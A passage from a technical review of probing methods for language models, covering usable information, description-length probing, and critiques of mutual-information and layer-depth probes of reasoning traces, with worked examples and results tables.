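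Pimentel and colleagues also need a baseline, but they change the hidden states rather than the labels. They replace each hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word, and calculate how much information the probe loses. When they used fastText word vectors for this, BERT appeared to hold more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it appeared to hold 0.13 bits less than the word vectors. The actual mutual information can't be lower for BERT, since its hidden states determine the word. The estimate was lower because a probe with limited training data can't extract everything, and the shortfall was larger for BERT. So even with 50 attempts per estimate, the results partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

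In practice, the choice of baseline matters less than the debate over it might suggest. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, both in theory and in experiments. The more important disagreement is about what to measure. Pimentel and colleagues measure the total information, and they accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about BERT. Hewitt and Liang want to measure something closer to how much of the processing needed to extract the information the model has already done. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and recommend that future research define it properly.

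Knowing how much information a layer holds is not enough to interpret a probe, as a recent experiment illustrates. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same two layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. They applied the probes to two kinds of failed solutions to mathematics problems. In the first kind, "near misses", the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested. In the second kind, one step made recovery very unlikely. The probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored the second kind higher than a near miss 76 percent of the time. The probe trained partly on how often the model recovered from each point did so only 40 percent of the time. The probes also differed in their attention pattern and training schedule,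 so the difference in training labels may not fully explain this reversal. But both probes read the same layers, so a difference in the information those layers hold can't explain it.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes ease of extraction precise by limiting the computation available to the reader. Its example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, the message carries as much information about the plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but in practice it is useless to anyone without the key.

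Their definition starts with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f(t | r) over all f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that a function in V can achieve when predicting T without access to R. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies.

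Suppose a hidden state contains two independent random bits, and the property is whether they differ. The mutual information is 1 bit, since the two bits determine the answer. But neither bit alone helps, and no weighted sum of them does better than guessing, so the usable information for a linear probe is zero. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it as a third number, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. People usually mean this increase when they say that a network has built a representation.

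Usable information also removes part of the dispute over probe size, because a linear probe directly estimates the information available to linear probes, even though it estimates mutual information poorly. However, every result then depends on the chosen family of probes. When Spiridonov and colleagues reconstructed layers' inputs from their outputs, larger decoders kept recovering more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck. The choice of decoder had less effect on comparisons between the trained and random networks. The linear and largest decoders agreed on which network allowed better reconstruction in 18 of 20 cases.

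In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used this framework to reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They noted that assigning every sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, although BERT's hidden states are more useful. They concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

Hewitt and colleagues also improved the usual baseline comparison. A layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and subtracting the baseline score from the layer's score would suggest that the layer had contributed nothing. They instead train one probe on the word vector and the hidden state together, and another on the word vector with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference between the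 two scores estimates conditional usable information, which is what the hidden state adds to the word vector.

Conditional probing helps with a question Hewitt and Liang left open, which is whether layer 1 or layer 2 of ELMo better represents parts of speech. With simple subtraction, layer 1 added 0.20 bits to the word vectors and layer 2 added 0.16. With conditional probing, layer 1 added 0.22 bits and layer 2 added 0.20. About half of layer 1's lead therefore came from information already in the word vectors that layer 2 had partly lost. Layer 1 still scored slightly higher, although layer 2 is more selective. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the upper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors was fading, while the part that depended on context lasted much longer.

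### Description length

Usable information doesn't reflect how many examples a probe needs before it predicts well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this by treating probing as data compression. Alice has hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If their shared probe assigns probability p to a label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

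Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, and sending him one would cost bits too. In the version called online coding, the two train identical probes as they go:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure. They divide the data into eleven blocks. The first holds 0.1 percent of the examples, and each later block roughly doubles the total so far, until the last one completes the set.
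2. Alice sends the labels in the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his copy to decode it.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

The total number of bits is the online code length. A researcher can calculate it without sending anything, by training the eleven-block sequence of probes and adding up their losses. A probe that learns the pattern from a few examples gives a shorter code than one that needs most of the data, even if both end up equally accurate.

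Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which assigns each word a random tag. The training set had about 950,000 words and 45 tags, so sending every tag without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which was known to have low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
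|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for real parts of speech. This is probably because layer 0 gives "love" the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so no probe can tag every occurrence correctly. The control task has no such ambiguity, so a large probe with enough data can memorise the tags. Memorising them makes the code longer, because one word's random tag doesn't help the probe predict another's, while real tags follow patterns that it can learn early.

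Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. At layer 0, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length gave the right order in all ten. Code length also consistently distinguished layer 1 from layer 2, whereas which of the two layers had higher accuracy changed with the random seed.

Code length can also separate trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, a probe on layer 1 of trained ELMo was 97.8 percent accurate, compared with 95.7 percent when random weights replaced the trained ones above the word vectors. The code was about 50 percent longer with random weights, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

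Belinkov notes that description length depends on the choice of probe, just as accuracy does. Code lengths also grow with the number of labels and are longer for labels that are harder to guess in the first place. The comparison above is fair partly because the two tasks have the same number of words and the random tags come from the same distribution as the real ones.

### Comparing different targets

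Many probing studies compare targets that are not so well matched. A researcher might ask whether a hidden state contains more information about the next token or about the one five places later, and compare the losses of two probes. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give a simple example of how this goes wrong. Let X be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and consider two targets:

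- Y₁ is always 0.
- Y₂ equals X with probability one half, and is otherwise 0.

A probe that reads X predicts Y₁ perfectly. On Y₂ even the best possible probe often fails, because it can't know whether the answer will be X or 0. Judged by their losses, X seems to contain more information about Y₁. In fact it contains none, since there was nothing to learn about a constant, while its mutual information with Y₂ is about 1.66 bits. (The original example draws X from the interval between 0 and 10, but the figure of 1.66 bits requires ten separate values. With a continuous X, the mutual information would be infinite.)

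The error comes from ignoring how uncertain each target was to begin with. Subtracting the probe's loss from the target's entropy fixes this example. For Y₁, the entropy and the loss are both 0 bits, so the gain is 0 bits. For Y₂, the entropy is 2.66 bits and the best probe's cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the gain is 1.66 bits. With real hidden states, the gain is still only a lower bound on the information, and the bound may be looser for one target than for the other.

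When the target is continuous, Xu and colleagues' usable information can also depend on the target's units. For linear probes with squared error, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that multiplying the target by 10 makes usable information 100 times larger, although the mutual information doesn't change. Dividing each target by its standard deviation, or reporting R² alone, avoids this problem. Class labels such as "singular" and "plural" avoid it too, because they have no units.

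Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid supervised probes by training a network to compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information from the counts. In tests with known answers, this method correctly ranked relationships by strength. But the result describes the codes rather than the hidden states, and in one path-finding task the compression reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. With 64 codes, the measure can't exceed 6 bits, however much information the hidden states share. They therefore interpret only relative differences within one experimental setting. Other researchers use neither probes nor codes, and replace mutual information with another measure of dependence, such as the kernel-based HSIC.

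## What does the mutual-information probe of reasoning traces measure?

The probe probably measures how closely one hidden state resembles another, which is different from mutual information. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* to find the points in a model's written-out reasoning that carry the most information about the correct answer. They found that the score jumps at a few tokens, often words such as "So" and "Wait", and concluded that these "thinking tokens" are crucial to reasoning. Their experiments give some evidence that the words matter, but the evidence that the hidden states behind the words are unusually informative is much weaker.

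### From a reasoning trace to a list of peaks

Qian and colleagues studied six reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Five are Qwen and Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth is QwQ-32B. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a problem and let it write its reasoning. The researchers sampled 100 competition problems from a standard collection called MATH.
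2. For each generated token t, save the last-layer hidden state hₜ from which the model predicted that token.
3. Feed the correct answer to the same model as a separate text, and save its last-layer hidden state h_y.
4. Compute a score mₜ for the dependence between hₜ and h_y, using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).
5. Call token t a mutual-information peak if mₜ > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores in that trace.

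In the final version of the paper, Qian and colleagues define the "correct answer" in step 3 as the worked solution together with the final result. A high score could therefore reflect a resemblance to the text of a solution rather than information about the result.

The traces are also short, averaging between 490 and 512 tokens. The average for the largest model is exactly 512.00, so the researchers probably stopped generation at 512 tokens. Reasoning models often need more than that for competition problems, so many of the traces may have ended before the model reached an answer.

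### HSIC

HSIC is high when cases that are close together on one variable also tend to be close together on the other. Computing it takes n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). A Gaussian kernel first converts the distance between each two cases into a similarity between 0 and 1:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two cases can be and still count as similar. A second table, L, holds the same similarities for y. After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

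HSIC = Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

where K̃ and L̃ are the centred tables. Suppose there are four cases, and x puts them into two tight pairs that lie far apart. If y pairs the cases in the same way, HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If y pairs each case with one from the other group, HSIC is 0.

Qian and colleagues chose HSIC because mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. Like mutual information, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data is zero only if the variables are independent, so it is a reasonable test of whether two variables are related at all. Interpreting the peaks is more demanding because they depend on how the size of the score compares from one token to the next.

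### How many peaks would noise produce?

The outlier rule in step 5, from the statistician John Tukey, flags some values in almost any long list. For normally distributed values, Q1 and Q3 lie 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the threshold is 2.70 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.35 percent of values exceed it. Exponentially distributed values are mostly small, with a long tail of larger ones. When their mean is 1, Q1 = ln(4/3) and Q3 = ln 4, so the threshold is 3.03, and 4.8 percent of values exceed it.

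The table compares these rates with those Qian and colleagues report. Peak height is the peaks' average distance from the trace's median, in units of Q3 − Q1. The base model is the corresponding model without the extra reasoning training.

| Scores from | Peaks per trace | Share of tokens | Peak height: base model | Peak height: reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 0.51% | 2.63 | 2.75 |
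| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 1.10% | not reported | not reported |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.8 | 2.12% | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.6 | 3.24% | 2.43 | 3.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.3 | 3.59% | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.5 | 4.80% | 3.36 | 4.52 |
| Normal noise, 512 values | 1.8 | 0.35% | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Exponential noise, 512 values | 24.6 | 4.81% | 3.04 | 3.04 |

All six models fall between the two kinds of noise, and Llama-8B has almost exactly as many peaks as exponential noise. A small share of peaks is therefore no evidence of structure, though it doesn't show that the scores are random either. The rule also ignores the order of the tokens. Shuffling a trace would leave its number of peaks unchanged, so the count doesn't test whether the score rises suddenly. Points scattered at random are also unevenly spaced, so the uneven spacing that Qian and colleagues report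 isn't evidence of structure either.

The comparison with base models is better evidence that training changed something. Peaks are higher in the reasoning model in all five pairs, and Qian and colleagues also found higher peaks in the reasoning model in two pairs on science and medical questions. But the base models have peaks too, and in two of the Qwen pairs the differences are only 0.12 and 0.05, reported without a margin of error. Three of the five reasoning models exceed the 3.04 expected from exponential noise, but so does the Llama-8B base model, which had no extra training in reasoning.

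### What serves as the sample?

Mutual information is a property of a joint distribution, so estimating it takes many pairs. The neural estimator that Gritsai and colleagues trained takes a set of independently drawn pairs, and they tested it with 10 to 500. An example in the PyTorch documentation computes HSIC from ten pairs of vectors. But a reasoning trace supplies only one hidden state and one answer vector at a given token. With a single pair (n = 1), the HSIC formula gives 0/0. Qian and colleagues set out the formula in an appendix but don't define n there.

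A researcher could solve this by using problems as the sample, pairing the hidden state at token 50 of each of the 100 traces with the answer to that trace's problem. But that would give one curve for the whole collection, and Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem. Within one problem the correct answer is fixed, so its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with any hidden state.

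Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) give more detail in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*. They applied the probe to three of the same models and report that they followed Qian and colleagues' implementation. Their input is the first 512 numbers of a token's hidden state and of the answer vector, which they average over the answer's tokens. The obvious way to get a sample from these two vectors is to pair their numbers by position, which gives a sample size of n = 512.

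If the code does this, the score is a measure of resemblance between two vectors. Individual numbers in a hidden state usually differ by much less than a bandwidth of 50. When differences are small compared with σ, the kernel is close to 1 − (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2σ², and the formula simplifies to

HSIC ≈ (covariance of the two lists of numbers)² / σ⁴

The probe's score is large when the numbers in one vector rise and fall with the numbers in the other, or when one set rises exactly as the other falls. This resemblance may be worth studying, but the score doesn't measure how much a reader would learn about the answer from the hidden state.

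The code also seems to depart from the printed formula, because the reported scores are higher than the formula allows. With a Gaussian kernel, the formula can't exceed (n/(n − 1))²/4, which is about 0.25 for 512 pairs and 1 for two pairs. In Qian and colleagues' results, the Qwen models' average scores range from 1.3 to 4.0, and Yauw and colleagues report average peaks as high as 3.14. Both groups probably used a normalised version of HSIC that neither describes.

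The wording of the answer also affects the score. Yauw and colleagues found that the probe failed on logic problems when the answer was the single word "True" or "False". They got usable scores by replacing it with a sentence of the form "The expression … evaluates to True". A reader who has the problem learns the same thing from either version, so a measure of information about the answer should not depend on the wording.

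A researcher could score each trace against the solution to a different problem and see whether the same tokens stand out. This control would help show whether the peaks relate to the correct answer at all, but neither paper reports it.

### The error bounds are about a different quantity

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems that relate information to the model's error rate. Let y be the correct answer and |Y| the number of possible answers. The theorems state that

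error rate ≥ [H(y) − I − H_b] / log₂(|Y| − 1)

error rate ≤ ½ [H(y) − I]

Here H_b is the entropy of whether the model is right, which is at most 1 bit, and I is a sum over the trace:

I = Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁) = I(y; h₁, …, h_T)

Each term is the information that one hidden state adds beyond all the earlier ones, and the terms add up to the information in the whole trace. If there are 16 equally likely answers and the hidden states carry 1 bit about which is correct, the first bound implies that the model is wrong at least 51 percent of the time. The second bound implies that it is wrong at most 150 percent of the time, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

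The plotted curve instead shows the score of each hidden state by itself. Suppose two hidden states hold the same single bit about the answer. Each has a mutual information of 1 bit with the answer, but the second adds nothing to the first, so the sum is 1 bit. A peak can therefore contribute nothing to the quantity in the theorems. Conversely, two hidden states that give no information about the answer separately can reveal it in combination.

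Measured across problems, the true mutual information between the hidden state and the correct answer would stay at H(y), the entropy of the answer, throughout the reasoning, so its curve would have no peaks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer almost surely gives different texts different hidden states. The hidden state that predicts the first token of the reasoning therefore identifies the problem, and a well-posed problem has one correct answer. In principle, that hidden state and every later one contain all the information about the answer. The usable information can still change during the reasoning, but measuring it requires a trained probe.

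This also exposes a gap in the second theorem. If the hidden states determine the answer, the theorem's upper bound on the model's error rate is 0, which means the model never makes a mistake. The proof gets this result by replacing the model's error rate with that of the best possible guess from the hidden states. If a model's hidden states contained the right answer to every yes-or-no question but the model always wrote the opposite, its error rate would be 1 and the bound would still be 0.

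Qian and colleagues acknowledge in the final version that the total information has a ceiling and that longer reasoning can add noise. They present the theorems as insight into traces of a fixed length. A measure of what each reasoning step adds would fit the theorems better. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025) quantify this "information gain" in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*.

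### Changing the bandwidth changes the peaks

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) notes that changing the variables' units or coordinates doesn't change their mutual information. But multiplying every hidden state by 10 changes HSIC unless σ also grows tenfold, so the HSIC score depends on the researcher's choice of σ.

Yauw and colleagues tested how much the bandwidth matters by running the probe on Qwen-7B at five values. For each value, they recorded the percentage of problems with at least one peak, using 200 problems of each type.

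| Problems | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.0 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94.0 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 60.5 |
| Commonsense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 88.0 |

The model, the traces and the answers are the same in every column. On logic problems, peaks disappear at the middle bandwidths and return at the wide ones. Even in mathematics, the share of problems with a peak rises from about half to nearly all as the bandwidth changes, though Yauw and colleagues describe mathematics and code as robust because detection never collapses in either.

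The kernel width also affects which tokens appear at the peaks. On logic problems, most peaks fall on punctuation when the kernel is narrow, and on words such as "So" and "The" when σ is 100 or more. Yauw and colleagues suggest that a wide kernel smooths the scores and lets meaningful words stand out. In mathematics, though, punctuation and whitespace are still the most common peaks at σ = 200, according to their breakdown.

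Qian and colleagues chose the bandwidth σ by a grid search between 50 and 400 but don't report the selection criterion. On Qwen-7B's logic problems, one value in that range yields no peaks, while another yields peaks in most problems. If they chose the value that gave the clearest peaks, the peaks are clear partly because of the search.

### Which words occur at peaks?

To interpret the peaks, Qian and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each peak and took the most probable token. In the four larger or Llama-based R1 models, the common tokens were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay". Qwen-7B had more of "To", "and" and "Since", and QwQ-32B more of "the" and "we". The list therefore mixes words that suggest reflection with some of the most common words in English. The researchers counted how often each word occurs at peaks, but a frequent word will occur there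 often even if peaks fall at random. The counts need to be compared with how often each word occurs elsewhere in the same traces.

Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that the probe reads the last layer, where the model uses the hidden state to select the next token. Two hidden states that both lead to "So" are likely to be similar whatever the problem. If the score measures similarity to an answer vector, it may separate words by type without reflecting any information about the answer. In Yauw and colleagues' logic problems, "True" and "False" also appear at peaks, and one of those words always occurs in the answer sentence.

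Peaks at the opening word of the trace support this explanation. Yauw and colleagues found that Qwen-14B began all 200 of its mathematics traces with "Okay", and Qwen-7B began 192 of 200 with "First". This first position was a peak in 27 to 58 percent of traces, depending on the model. The model has not written any reasoning at that point, so the peak can't mark a step that brought it closer to the answer.

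Yauw and colleagues also generated three traces per problem with different random seeds. The opening word was also the most stable peak across these traces, but the other peaks varied a great deal. For problems with peaks, an average of 28 percent of a problem's peaks occurred in all three traces for Qwen-14B, 23 percent for Qwen-7B and 9 percent for Llama-8B. Yauw and colleagues conclude that a study based on a single trace can support claims about the general distribution of peaks, but not about particular tokens.

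Yauw and colleagues also tried to link peaks to the quality of the reasoning. They called a problem "genuine" if the model solved it all three times and at least one peak recurred in every trace, and "lucky" if the model solved it at least once without a recurring peak. They report that genuine problems have fewer peaks, but in their counts genuine problems have more. Most of this difference follows from the definitions, because every genuine problem must have at least one peak, while 99 of the 120 lucky problems for Qwen-14B had none in any trace. When they compared the stability of peaks with correctness alone, they found no significant relationship in any of the three models.

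### Suppressing the thinking tokens

Qian and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from an intervention. They prevented the model from generating a number of thinking tokens by setting those tokens' probability to zero, and measured its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. As a control, they suppressed the same number of other tokens chosen at random. Accuracy fell substantially without the thinking tokens but hardly at all in the control. They plot the results as curves but don't list the accuracies.

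The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes rose as Qian and colleagues suppressed more tokens. They found that the model used other wording to get around the ban, sometimes writing "But wait" when it couldn't write "Wait". A model that can express the same thought in other words doesn't depend on one particular token, though Qian and colleagues take the fluctuations as further support for the importance of thinking tokens.

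The experiment shows that banning common reasoning words harms performance. How specific this effect is to those words depends on the control, which banned random tokens. These models have vocabularies of well over 100,000 tokens, most of which would never appear in a solution to a mathematics problem. If the random tokens came from the full vocabulary, banning them would have had little effect, regardless of what thinking tokens do. A stricter control would ban words that are just as frequent and as likely to start a sentence, but that rarely occur at mutual-information peaks.

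A finer test is to measure how the chance of success changes at each token. The LessWrong post *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* measures this by cutting a reasoning trace after every token, sampling 20 continuations from each point and recording how many reach the right answer. With only 20 samples, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the post's examples are hand-picked. With more samples, the same method could show whether the success rate changes more at mutual-information peaks than at other tokens, including other occurrences of the same word.

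Neither method tests the claim about hidden states. The ban blocks a word wherever it would occur, whether or not the hidden state there has a high score. It also takes effect after the model has computed that hidden state, so the state is unchanged. Accuracy could fall because the hidden state held information about the answer or because having "Wait" in the text helps the model generate what follows, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

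Qian and colleagues did change hidden states in another experiment, called representation recycling. Whenever the model produced a thinking token, they passed the hidden state through one of the middle or upper layers a second time. This raised Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by 20 percent of its original score, or at most five more problems. They again chose where to intervene by the word rather than by a measured peak in mutual information, and they compared the results with the unmodified model rather than with recycling at other words. The gain could therefore come from extra computation at any token.

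The probe's use of the last layer makes the claim even harder to test. In a standard transformer, later tokens attend to earlier tokens' hidden states as they enter each layer, but never to the last layer's output. The hidden state that the probe scores can therefore affect the rest of the reasoning only through the next word it selects. The model can use any other information in that state about the answer only if an earlier layer also contains it. A proper test would alter the earlier-layer hidden states at high-scoring and low-scoring occurrences of the same word, keep the word fixed, and compare how often the model still reaches the right answer.

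## What does the depth probe of reasoning traces measure?

The depth probe measures the layer at which a language model's next-token distribution, read through the logit lens, first comes close to its final distribution. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* as a measure of reasoning effort. They found that answers with a larger share of tokens that settle in late layers are usually more accurate. This association is fairly consistent in direction, but it doesn't show that late settling reflects effort. A token can also settle late because the logit lens decodes the middle layers inaccurately, or because of the kind of word it is.

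### From layers to a ratio

The mutual-information probe scores only the last layer, whereas the depth probe compares all of them. For each generated token, it works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens after each layer, which gives one next-token distribution per layer.
2. Measure how far each distribution lies from the last layer's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
3. Record the settling depth, which is the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less.
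4. Call the token a deep-thinking token if its settling depth is at least 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up.

The deep-thinking ratio of an answer is the share of its tokens that pass step 4. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so a token counts as deep if it settles at layer 31 or later.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the entropy of two distributions' average with the average of their entropies:

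JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 bit if no token is possible under both. Chen and colleagues don't state their units, but they almost certainly used bits, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so at that threshold every token would have settled at layer 1.

A threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. If the last layer is certain of one token, an earlier layer comes within the threshold once it gives that token a probability of about 0.29. If the earlier layer gives 0.30 to that token and 0.70 to a wrong one, the divergence is 0.49, and the token counts as settled although the earlier layer favours the wrong word. A token can also count as unsettled although the top choice never changed. If an earlier layer is certain of the eventual top choice but the last layer gives that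 choice only 0.25, the divergence is 0.55, which is over the threshold.

### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

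The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question and sorted the answers into five equal bins by their deep-thinking ratio. They calculated the average accuracy in each bin and the Pearson correlation, r, across the five bins. They did the same for answer length and for several measures of the model's confidence. One of these, self-certainty, is the average distance of the model's next-token distributions from a uniform distribution. The table summarises the results for the 32 combinations of model variant and benchmark.

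| Measure | Average r | Lowest r | Negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | −0.657 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | −0.532 | 3 |
| Shortness (fewer tokens) | 0.594 | −0.871 | 3 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 | −0.801 | 4 |
| Log probability | 0.527 | −0.857 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | −0.795 | 10 |

The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in only two cases, both on AIME 2024. The correlation was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium reasoning level. In the same two cases, shortness correlated with accuracy at 0.869 and 0.827.

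The deep-thinking ratio's lead over the other measures depends on a few results. It beat shortness in 20 of the 32 combinations, but its higher average comes from GPT-OSS-120B at the low level, the only variant whose longer answers were mostly better. Without that variant, shortness averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68. The ratio also beat self-certainty in 20 combinations, but two of them account for nearly all of the difference in the averages. Chen and colleagues object that shortness is post hoc, because it relies on having already noticed that shorter answers tend to be better. That is a fair reason not to call it a theory of reasoning, but shortness is still an easy-to-compute predictor that any other measure should improve on.

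### What five bins do to a correlation

Averaging answers within bins removes most of the variation that makes individual answers hard to predict. Suppose accuracy in the five bins is 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78 percent. If the bins are evenly spaced on the ratio, r is exactly 1. But for individual answers, the correlation between bin number and correctness is only about 0.06, because every bin has mostly right answers but also many wrong ones. A high r over five bins therefore shows that accuracy rises steadily with the ratio, but not that it rises by much.

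A correlation from five points is also noisy. If two quantities were unrelated, five independent, normally distributed points would give a correlation of 0.687 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in five. Chen and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over 30 random seeds, but they don't report how much r varied. The better evidence is that 30 of the 32 correlations are positive, though these aren't independent because they share models and questions.

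The table gives another reason to interpret r cautiously, because its sign can depend on how the bins are spaced. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so log probability and negative perplexity rank the answers identically and put them in the same bins with the same accuracies. Only the spacing of the bins along the axis differs. For GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level on AIME 2025, r is 0.616 with log probability but −0.677 with negative perplexity. A few answers with very high perplexity could move one bin far from the others and reverse the sign.

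### Effort or length?

The deep-thinking ratio is the number of late-settling tokens divided by the length of the answer, so it measures the share of tokens that settle late, not their number. In an example from AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer after 27,724 tokens, with a ratio of 13.9 percent, and a right one after 3,725 tokens, with a ratio of 19.0 percent. The wrong answer therefore had about 3,850 late-settling tokens and the right one about 710. If each of these tokens represented the same amount of effort, the model would have put over five times as much effort into the wrong answer.

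The association between the deep-thinking ratio and accuracy reverses when the reasoning level changes. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a higher level made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate but lowered its ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that higher levels spread the computation over more tokens, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes.

The same dilution could explain part of the main result. Longer answers were usually less accurate, and if the extra text is mainly easy words, it also lowers the ratio. Comparing similarly long answers to the same question would test this, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

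### How much depends on the settings?

Chen and colleagues varied the two cut-offs on one model and one benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B at the high level on GPQA-Diamond. With depth fractions of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, accuracy always rose with the ratio. The divergence threshold mattered more. The trend was clear at 0.5 and 0.75 but flatter at 0.25, where an earlier layer has to match the last one more closely before the token counts as settled. (Their discussion states that a lower depth fraction reduces the ratio. By their formula it widens the band of deep layers, so it can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged.)

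The choice of distance had a larger effect. For GPT-OSS-120B at the medium level, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence but asymmetric, and with the cosine distance between hidden states.

| Distance | r on AIME 2025 | r on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| Cosine distance | 0.633 | 0.172 |
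| KL divergence | −0.698 | 0.409 |

The paper attributes the KL results to numerical instability. Another possible reason is that it kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much stricter for KL divergence than for Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the last layer puts all its probability on one token, an earlier layer must give that token a probability of at least 0.71 to meet the KL threshold, compared with 0.29 for Jensen-Shannon. Either way, the sign of the association depends on how closeness to the last layer's output is defined, and the idea of effort doesn't determine which definition to use.

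### Choosing among sampled answers

A more practical test is whether the ratio can identify the better answers to a question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 answers per problem and took a majority vote among the half with the highest ratios. They calculated each ratio from the first 50 tokens, so they could stop generating the other half early and save about 50 percent of the compute. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials.

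| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Half with highest ratio | Half with highest self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B medium, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
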